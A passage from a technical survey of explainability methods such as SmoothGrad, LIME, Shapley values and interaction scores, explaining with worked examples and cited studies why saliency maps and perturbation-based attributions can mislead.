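$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\bigr] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr],$$

so the average gradient is the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose output at $x$ is the average output around $x$. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a network with a single layer, softplus smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular bell-shaped noise and unlimited samples. In deeper networks the two methods only produce similar-looking maps. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, where softplus needs one.

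SmoothGrad makes explanations much more stable but only slightly more faithful. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) tested both properties on ResNet-50, a common image network. In the stability test, adding noise to the image changed the plain gradient's map by 0.67 and SmoothGrad's by 0.22. The faithfulness score, which combines insertion and deletion tests, rose only from 0.18 for the plain gradient to 0.23 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad took about 60 times as long as the plain gradient.

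SmoothGrad also does little to correct for saturation unless the noise is wide. For $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each feature gives scores of about 0.009, and even a standard deviation of 1 gives only 0.24. Kindermans and colleagues found that combining SmoothGrad with methods that are sensitive to shifts in the data did not remove that sensitivity.

Blurring also doesn't reliably remove a local trap. In the earlier two-feature example, the gradient was −0.31 for $a$, which can never change the class alone, and +0.2 for $b$, which can. Suppose the formula also holds outside the allowed range and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The slope for $a$ then shrinks to −0.09, but the slope for $b$ stays at exactly +0.2. The slope for $b$ changes at a constant rate, so the errors on either side cancel out. SmoothGrad would correctly rank $b$ first,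 but the positive slope would still suggest that raising $b$ only strengthens the prediction.

### Noise from depth and pooling

Two models can have nearly the same outputs but very different slopes. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) illustrates this by adding a fast, shallow ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to a model's training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. Some common network designs produce such ripples unintentionally.

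One reason the slope at one point misleads is the network's depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLU units in each layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in the network with one hidden layer, but in the network with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, so the slope at one input was almost useless for predicting the slope at the next.

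"The Shattered Gradients Problem" proves that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$ in a plain network, where $L$ is the number of layers between the unit being studied and the output. A ReLU unit passes a gradient back only when its own input is positive. Each of the two inputs activates half the units in a layer, but only a quarter are active for both, so each layer halves the correlation. After ten layers it is below 0.001.

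Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, lose this correlation far more slowly. With the usual rescaling between layers, it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, so it is about 0.1 after 100 layers. The proof covers only untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem. The proof therefore doesn't establish how much of the noise in a trained network's saliency map comes from depth.

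Muzellec and colleagues found another cause that persists after training. Many image networks shrink their internal grids by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, the gradient reaches only the position that held that value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. In ResNet-50, fine-grained variation in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, whether or not the network was trained. Average-pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole block, greatly reduced the effect. Striding, where a layer skips positions, also contributes.

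The proposed remedy, FORGrad, uses a Fourier transform to remove patterns finer than a cut-off from the gradient. On ResNet-50 it raised the faithfulness score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient, from 0.24 to 0.31 for integrated gradients, and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. The best perturbation method, RISE, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered gradient took less than one second. The filter did not change which methods passed a test that randomises the network's weights.

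These gains partly reflect the study's design, because Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise the same faithfulness score, although on different images. A second faithfulness measure hardly changed. Muzellec and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across methods, but one variant of SmoothGrad fell slightly, and the filter helped less on transformers, a newer type of network. Yavari and colleagues found that fine detail is not always noise. Their method alters coarse and fine patterns in the image separately before it computes gradients, and the best balance favoured fine patterns in two of the five networks they tested.

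Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, change the backward pass instead. ReLU and max-pooling normally either pass the gradient or block it completely, but their method lets a graded share through and takes roughly as much computation as one ordinary gradient. They tested this change in four explanation methods on three networks with five measures. It improved 46 of the 60 results and worsened seven, with seven unclear. It improved every comparison of how well maps picked out the right object, but the evidence on faithfulness was mixed. On ResNet-50, for example, SmoothGrad did slightly better with ordinary gradients on both measures that correlate attribution scores with changes in the output.

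### Slopes that do not affect the classification

A network that chooses among many classes turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. However, the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g$. Suppose two classes have scores $2x_1$ and 0, so only $x_1$ affects the prediction. Adding $50x_2$ to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, but it changes the first score's gradient from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 50)$. A saliency map of that score would rank $x_2$ far above $x_1$, although $x_2$ has no effect on the classification.

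*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG-19, another standard image network. In the altered network, Grad-CAM maps of the class score highlighted the upper left corner of a photograph instead of the soccer ball, but maps of the probability did not change.

An easy remedy is to explain the difference between two class scores, where $g$ also cancels out, but the user then has to choose which class to compare with. Another remedy is to explain the probability, but this makes saturation worse. With two classes, the gradient of $p$ is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% confident. This factor doesn't change the ranking of pixels at one input, but it does affect integrated gradients by giving confident parts of the path less weight. Miglani and colleagues note that this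 may reduce the noise from saturated stretches or amplify it.

The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine $g$. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this happens because the class scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained one network to make its scores a better model of the images, and another to make them a worse one. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked lowest and measured the accuracy, which should hardly fall if those pixels are unimportant. The first network's gradients did better on this test than an ordinary network's, and the second's did worse. But the training also lowered the first network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 78.0% to 72.2%.

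The first network's gradients were even better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network didn't need. If another network's gradient explains a model better than the model's own gradient does, a saliency map that highlights the object may largely show what the class looks like, not, as is usually assumed, what the classifier used to tell it from other classes.

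### Training for smoother gradients

Most remedies so far change the explanation rather than the model, but training can instead make the model smoother. This fits Günther and colleagues' result that a gradient becomes informative once the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are low.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combine two techniques. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the error, and trains the network on the altered image. Feature-map smoothing blurs the grids of values inside the network, which reduces abrupt changes in the gradient. The table gives their results for plain gradients on two sets of photographs with ten classes each. Sparsity is higher when a map concentrates on fewer pixels. Output instability measures how much a map changes relative to the change in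 the network's scores, so lower values are better.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Sparsity, ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
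| Output instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable when they added noise to the images. But it also increased output instability, which smoothing only partly reversed. The gains in faithfulness are small compared with the drop in accuracy, which reached almost 30 percentage points on ImageNette. Their mathematical argument that low curvature keeps gradients stable covers only a single-layer model, so it doesn't provide the guarantee about slopes and curvature that Günther and colleagues' result requires.

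Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training, and 3.14 with smoothing added. Without knowing which network had produced each map, the students put the most trust in one that was about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on both datasets in the study. Retraining also doesn't help someone who must explain a decision that an existing network has already made, because it produces a different network.

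## Perturbations: why removing features misleads

Perturbation methods make large changes to the input, so they can detect a feature's effect even where the gradient is zero. But a network needs a value for every feature, so "removing" a feature always means replacing its value with another. The score then depends on the replacement, and may reflect its effect on the network as well as the effect of losing the feature.

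### What replaces a missing feature

Suppose an edge detector computes the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels, $f = |x_1 - x_2|$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. For a dark pixel of 0.2 beside a bright pixel of 0.9, the output is 0.7. Each pixel's score is 0.7 minus the output after replacing that pixel.

| Replacement | Score of the dark pixel | Score of the bright pixel |
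|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| White (1) | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 |
| Blur (0.55, the average of the two) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Noise (every brightness equally likely) | 0.29 on average | 0.36 on average |
| Draw from data that are 80% black and 20% white | −0.04 on average | 0.38 on average |
| Generated fill-in that copies the neighbour | 0.7 | 0.7 |

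If the replacement is black, the dark pixel counts as evidence against the edge and the bright pixel accounts for it. If the replacement is white, the two pixels swap roles. None of these scores is a mistake, because they compare the image with different alternatives. Replacing a pixel with a draw from the data compares it with a typical pixel, blurring shows what fine detail contributes, and a fill-in shows how far the pixel departs from what could be predicted from its surroundings. But if a generator can restore an object from its surroundings, a fill-in gives that object a score near zero, however much the network relies on it.

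Software chooses what replaces a removed feature, and users may not notice. According to *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024), LIME's image version fills each removed patch with that patch's average colour by default. A patch of even colour, such as clear sky, hardly changes when LIME "removes" it, so LIME can't detect its effect.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, express the dependence on the replacement mathematically. They measure an explanation's error as

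$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $\Phi$ is the list of scores and $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input. The error is small when the scores correctly predict how much each change lowers the output. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is the best explanation for tiny changes to one feature. Occlusion is best for setting one feature to zero, and the Shapley value is best for removing random groups of features with a particular weighting (in both cases after multiplying $\Phi$ by the input). We therefore can't say which method is most faithful until we have chosen the changes that matter.

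### Images unlike the training data

If both pixels in the example have a brightness of 0.9, there is no edge and the output is 0. Blacking out one pixel raises the output to 0.9, because the mask itself creates an edge. A network trained on photographs can make the same mistake on a larger scale, because an image full of black squares is an off-distribution input, unlike those it was trained on. The change in output then has two parts:

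$$f(x) - f(x_{\text{masked}}) = \bigl[f(x) - f^{*}\bigr] + \bigl[f^{*} - f(x_{\text{masked}})\bigr].$$

Here $f^{*}$ is the output the model would give if it could ignore the missing region. The first bracket is the effect of losing the feature, and the second is the effect of the mask. A perturbation method measures only their sum, and most networks cannot compute $f^{*}$.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that the mask can have a large effect. They blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50. The network labelled one flatworm photograph "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. By the time a quarter of an image was black, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to its original one. Jain and colleagues also ran LIME with eight replacement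 colours, and the patches it ranked highest overlapped hardly more across colours than they would in random rankings.

Their remedy uses a vision transformer, a type of network that treats an image as a set of patches with known positions. The program can leave patches out altogether, so it needs no replacement colour. With patches missing, the transformer usually kept its prediction or moved to a related class. Its LIME explanations don't depend on the replacement colour because there isn't one, but this doesn't show that they are right. Dropping the patches they ranked highest changed the transformer's predictions sooner than dropping random patches, which is better evidence. For ResNet-50, removing random patches changed predictions about as soon. But the remedy can't explain a decision by a network that needs a complete image.

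Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example. A transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs, $q_c$, with how often it does so on complete inputs, $p_c$:

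$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If the model classifies half the complete scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The measure can miss errors that cancel out. For example, the bias would be zero if masking changed as many predictions from healthy to tumour as from tumour to healthy.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network. They multiply its class scores by a fitted matrix and add fitted constants, so that predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions as closely as possible. This often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture, although retraining did better on the brain scans. LIME and SHAP rankings also improved on a test of whether the top-ranked features alone preserve the model's confidence. However, the correction is fitted to preserve predictions when features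 are missing, so some of this improvement follows from the fitting itself. The correction also aims to keep the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour. Finally, the resulting LIME and SHAP scores explain the corrected model, not the original.

Realistic fill-ins deal with strange-looking images more directly, but they don't necessarily make explanations more stable. In *Inpainting Insights*, ten runs of ordinary LIME on each image had an average agreement of 0.889. Two versions that use generated content scored lower, with 0.852 for a recent photorealistic one and 0.723 for LIME-G, an older one introduced in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. The higher score doesn't mean ordinary LIME is more faithful, since a mask that always misleads the network in the same way also produces consistent explanations.

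### Where LIME's instability comes from

LIME replaces random sets of image patches, called superpixels, and fits its scores to the model's outputs. In the version that Tan, Tian and Li (2023) analyse in *GLIME*, each patch is equally likely to stay or go, and the regression solves

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{-m_k/\sigma^2}\bigl(f(z_k) - w^{\top}z'_k\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Here $m_k$ is the number of patches replaced in sample $k$, $z_k$ is the altered image, and $z'_k$ lists which patches are still present. The kernel width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weights shrink, and $\lambda$ penalises large scores.

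**Sampling.** Tan and colleagues argue that the weights are the main cause of LIME's instability, although Ribeiro and colleagues expected them to make it "fairly robust to sampling noise". With 20 patches and the default width of 0.25, a typical sample loses ten patches and gets a weight of $e^{-160}$, or about $10^{-70}$. Even a sample that loses one patch gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and only about one sample in 50,000 loses fewer than two. The penalty therefore outweighs the data and pushes every score towards zero. The ranking then depends on tiny differences between scores, which change with each random draw.

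Tan and colleagues measured this on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches two lists share by the number that appear in either list. With the default width, the index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two lists typically shared about 11 of their 20 patches. LIME became more stable when they removed the weights.

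Their fix, GLIME, samples altered images close to the original, so it can weight them all equally. One version keeps each patch with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and gives the same result as LIME with unlimited samples. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples at the default width.

But stability at that width may mean very little. The formula keeps each patch with a probability of about 0.9999999, so 400 samples of a 20-patch image would almost certainly all be identical to the original. The regression would then give every patch the same score, which is perfectly stable but uninformative about the model. The sample size that guarantees an accurate result also grows with $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at this width. The case for GLIME is stronger at wider settings. With $\sigma = 1$, each patch stays with probability 0.73, so the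 samples vary, and GLIME still needed fewer of them than LIME to reach similar stability.

Another version of GLIME adds random noise to the image and needs no replacement value. This makes it closely related to SmoothGrad, so it can miss features in saturated regions when the noise is narrow. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a similar noise-based version of LIME change gradually as the input changes. However, narrowing the noise to make explanations more local weakens this guarantee proportionally.

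**Kernel width.** Changing the kernel width can reverse a ranking even without any random variation. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to its score if patch A is present, and 0.7 if at least one of patches B and C is present. With a very narrow kernel, only the perturbed images missing a single patch matter. Removing A lowers the model's score by 0.2, while removing B or C alone changes nothing, so the importance scores for A, B and C are $(0.2, 0, 0)$. With a very wide kernel, all eight combinations of patches get equal weight. B adds 0.7 in the half of the cases where C is missing, and C does the same where B is missing, so the importance scores are $(0.2, 0.35, 0.35)$ and A drops from first to last.

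*s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) found similar reversals in a wine classifier. LIME's tabular version uses a default width of 0.75, for which the paper found no justification. A width of 0.1 set every score to zero, and a width of 100 changed the order of the features. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that even for a linear model, changing one of LIME's parameters can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. *Green LIME* suggests a small width for highly nonlinear models, but users rarely know the model's shape in advance. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes, among other repairs, a search for a width at which the surrogate model is both stable and a good fit. That removes the arbitrary default, but the model above would still have two defensible rankings.

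A sample's weight also depends on the distance measure. With cosine distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for text, a sample that loses half its patches gets a weight of about 0.25 at the default width, instead of $10^{-70}$. Studies of "LIME" that use the same nominal width may therefore be testing very different methods.

**Segmentation.** *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) found that how a method divides an image affects its results more than how it calculates the scores. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scanned invoices, budgets and forms by running LIME repeatedly and measuring the rank correlation between runs. The fit in the table is the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces.

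| Division of the page | Rank correlation between runs | Fit of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Grid of 4 × 4 cells | 0.975 | 0.508 |

Much of the gain comes from having fewer patches, because the regression then has fewer scores to estimate. Stability also fell when Telnoff and colleagues used finer grids. Even with the text boxes, the regression left almost half the variation in the output unexplained, so a stable ranking can still come from a regression that approximates the model poorly.

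How the page is divided into features also affects which faults an engineer can find. Classifiers trained on these documents often rely on identification codes printed on the page. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents, and with text boxes as the features, LIME ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five patches in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. This comparison favours text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 documents where text boxes had ranked the code first. But earlier studies had found that accuracy drops when the codes are hidden, so the shortcut is real. Text boxes would also miss some shortcuts, such as one in a logo or a margin.

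More samples reduce random variation but can't correct a poor division or width. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) therefore first measures how much explanations vary between random seeds, and uses that as a noise floor for judging other differences. It also cites Covert and Lee's finding that the random variation in Kernel SHAP is too large to ignore at practical sample sizes.

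### Similar inputs with different explanations

Explanations can also change when the input barely does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched the neighbourhood of each input for the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert},$$

where $e(x)$ is the explanation of $x$ and $x'$ is a nearby input. LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably for a small neural network. On handwritten digits, small changes affected all the methods in the study, and LIME most of all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that perturbation methods were generally less stable than gradient methods. However, unless the random seed is fixed, this ratio also counts LIME's variation between runs, and dividing by a tiny distance magnifies it.

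The model itself may also be unstable. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image and found that the model misclassified about half of the noisy versions. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. An explanation should change if the model's reasons have changed, so in a test based only on similar-looking images, an unstable model makes the explanation method look unstable. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare explanations only between nearby inputs that the model assigns to the same class with similar scores. This is fairer to the method, but two inputs can have similar scores for different reasons. Stability alone is also easy to achieve, because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable, as Yeh and colleagues point out.

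### Shapley values and impossible inputs

LIME replaces patches independently, even if they always occur together in real images. Supporters of interventional and observational Shapley values have long disagreed about whether this is acceptable. Interventional values also replace features independently, while observational values fill in the absent features to fit the known ones.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very simple case. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it never reads $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input $(1,1)$, the expected output given each group of known features is:

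| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the row for $x_2$. If we know that $x_2 = 1$, then $x_1$ must also be 1, so the observational version expects an output of 1. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution when it comes first and when it comes second:

$$\text{Interventional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 + 0) = 0$$

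$$\text{Observational:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + 0\right) = \tfrac14, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + 0\right) = \tfrac14$$

The observational version gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues consider this a conceptual error. They argue that the inputs to a program cause its output, and that setting one input doesn't change the others, even if the features are related in the outside world. The absent features should therefore keep their usual distribution. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used independent replacement only as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement is correct. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) likewise concludes that nobody should use the conditional version when features are correlated.

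Defenders of the observational version reply that independent replacement produces impossible inputs. In this example it includes $(1, 0)$, which never occurs. This does no harm when the model is simply $x_1$, but consider

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,x_1(1 - x_2).$$

This model gives the same output as $f$ for both inputs that can occur, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. But $g(1,0) = 11$, so the interventional scores at $(1,1)$ change from $(½, 0)$ to $(3, -2.5)$, while the observational scores stay at $(¼, ¼)$. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that computing interventional values generally requires evaluating the model on off-distribution inputs. Someone can therefore hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP by making the model give innocuous outputs on such inputs.

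Supporters of the interventional version can answer that $f$ and $g$ are different programs, and that the difference would matter if somebody submitted $(1, 0)$. That is a good reason for an engineer to prefer interventional values, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model treats real cases as it does. As Sarpong and Commey point out, though, observational values require an estimate of how all the features depend on each other, and errors in that estimate affect the scores.

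The dispute matters most when a feature stands in for a protected characteristic. Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's postcode as input but not their ethnicity, and the two are correlated. Ethnicity then gets an interventional score of zero but can get a nonzero observational score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a debate over indirect influence, in which some researchers see it as an advantage to give credit to features that aren't inputs to the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. The two scores are more useful together in an audit of the lender, because a zero interventional score for ethnicity doesn't rule out indirect discrimination, and a nonzero observational score doesn't show that the model takes ethnicity as input.

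## Features that act together, and what a list of scores cannot say

Interventional and observational Shapley values both give each feature a single number, which is not enough when features interact. Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Interaction is a property of the model, whereas correlation between features is a property of the data. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the example of a model of bike rentals whose response to wind speed depends on the temperature. Both features still get a score, but those scores alone don't show the interaction.

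### Opposite rules with the same scores

Suppose an alarm reads two sensors, each either on (1) or off (0). Under an AND rule, the alarm sounds when both sensors are on; under an OR rule, when at least one is on; and under an XOR rule, when exactly one is on. The table compares these rules at the input $(1,1)$, using $(0,0)$ as the baseline. For contrast, it includes a rule with no interaction, which outputs the average of the two sensors.

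| Rule | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Change on removing one feature | Shapley scores | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0, 0 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | −½ | ½, ½ | 0 |

Under AND, a sensor adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. These contributions are 1 and 0 under OR, and 1 and −1 under XOR. Each sensor's Shapley score is the average of its two contributions, so AND, OR and the rule without interaction all get $(½, ½)$. XOR gets $(0, 0)$, the same scores as a model that ignores both sensors.

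These differences matter to anyone who has to act on the explanation. Switching off one sensor silences the alarm under AND, but under OR both must be switched off. Under XOR the alarm is already silent, and switching off either sensor alone would trigger it.

Changing the attribution method does not easily solve this. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1 under AND, OR and the average, so if interchangeable features must get equal scores, each score has to be ½. Occlusion, which doesn't satisfy completeness, gives different scores under the four rules (1, 0, −1 and ½). But under OR it gives both sensors a score of zero, as though neither mattered. Saturation causes the same problem in continuous models.

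### Scores for pairs and groups

An obvious response is to score pairs of features as well. The last column of the table contains

$$\bigl[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\bigr] - \bigl[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr],$$

which is the effect of the first sensor when the second is on, minus its effect when the second is off. The score is positive under AND because each sensor needs the other. It is negative under OR because either sensor can do the other's job, and more negative under XOR because each sensor reverses the other's effect.

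For larger groups, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, start from

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

Here $S$ is the group we want to score, $T$ is a set of other features that are present, and $v$ is the model's output with only the listed features present, as in the Shapley value. The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over every possible $T$, with weights that depend on the size of $T$. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every $T$ equally. With only two features, $T$ must be empty, so both indices give the scores in the table.

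We can't add these scores to the Shapley values. Under AND, the total would be ½ + ½ + 1 = 2, but the output rises by only 1. Harsanyi dividends avoid this by using only the empty $T$. For the first sensor, the second sensor and the pair, they are $(0, 0, 1)$ under AND, $(1, 1, -1)$ under OR and $(1, 1, -2)$ under XOR. They add up to the change in output, and we can reconstruct each rule's outputs from them. A feature's Shapley value is its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every group it belongs to. Under OR, for example, each sensor's Shapley value is 1 − ½ = ½.

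Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to the equal shares. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^3$ agree whenever each feature is either 0 or 1, so Shapley values with a zero baseline give each feature ½ in both cases. But $x_1x_2^3$ stays low until $x_2$ is nearly 1. Aumann-SHAP breaks each feature's change into small steps and divides the interaction according to how it builds up over those steps. As the steps get finer, the shares of $x_1x_2^3$ approach ¼ for $x_1$ and ¾ for $x_2$, the same scores that integrated gradients gives.

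On German credit data, this changed the ranking of features for 12.3% of cases. On heart-disease data, equal shares gave cholesterol a positive contribution where Aumann-SHAP gave a negative one, and Belahcen and Mussard call the positive score an error. Calling it an error assumes that the inputs between the two endpoints should count. Someone who cares only about the endpoints has no reason to prefer ¼ and ¾ to equal shares, and could instead report the interaction without dividing it.

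Butler and colleagues score pairs of features by applying integrated gradients to the model, then again to each feature's score, which is itself a function of the input. A feature's ordinary score is the sum of its pair scores, including the score for its pairing with itself. They tested this on a model fitted to 500 noisy samples of a formula with eight features. The formula multiplies $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, $x_6$, $x_7$ and $x_8$ together, and $x_5$ by $x_6$, while $x_4$ does not interact with any other feature. The scores for pairs and triples recovered these groups. In a model of Taipei house prices, distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly, although they examined only three houses.

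But interaction scores also depend on the method. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, applying integrated gradients twice gives ¼ to each feature paired with itself and ¼ to each of the two orderings of the mixed pair. Harsanyi dividends give the full score of 1 to the pair and nothing to either feature alone. The dividends describe the AND rule better, since neither feature has any effect by itself.

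### The cost of interaction scores

Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a thousand features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. An exact Shapley or Banzhaf interaction score requires the model's output for all $2^d$ combinations of $d$ features. Recent methods therefore assume that only a few groups of features matter.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) illustrate the need for such methods with the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words treat both "never" and "fails" as positive, and miss that the two words are positive only together, as a double negative. SPEX hides sets of words chosen using patterns from error-correcting codes, then works out which groups explain the changes in output. It handles inputs with about 1,000 features. In tests on two fairly small language models, it was up to 20% better than single-feature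 scores at predicting the output when random parts of the input were missing.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) found that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that when a large group of features matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. ProxySPEX uses this pattern by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs and reading the interactions from the trees, which takes a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. XOR breaks the pattern because, in the form SPEX uses, it equals $½ - ½(-1)^{x_1+x_2}$, which has a term for the pair of features but none for either feature alone.

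ProxySPEX explains the trees, which may not match the model exactly, as Thies and colleagues point out. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but can correct for the mismatch by adding an estimate of it. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier methods with both few and many runs of the model. However, the variance of the correction can grow in proportion to $d^{k-1}$ for groups of $k$ features among $d$, which is a factor of 10,000 for triples among 100 features. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is far larger than $d^{k-1}$. For long inputs, users usually have to accept the trees' interactions as an approximation of the model's.

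### The smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction

An explanation can also list features without scoring them. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if fixing their values keeps the predicted class the same, however the other features change within a chosen range. The full set is always sufficient, so the useful explanation is the smallest one. For the alarm at $(1,1)$, the smallest set contains both sensors under AND but only one under OR, so it distinguishes two rules that have identical Shapley scores.

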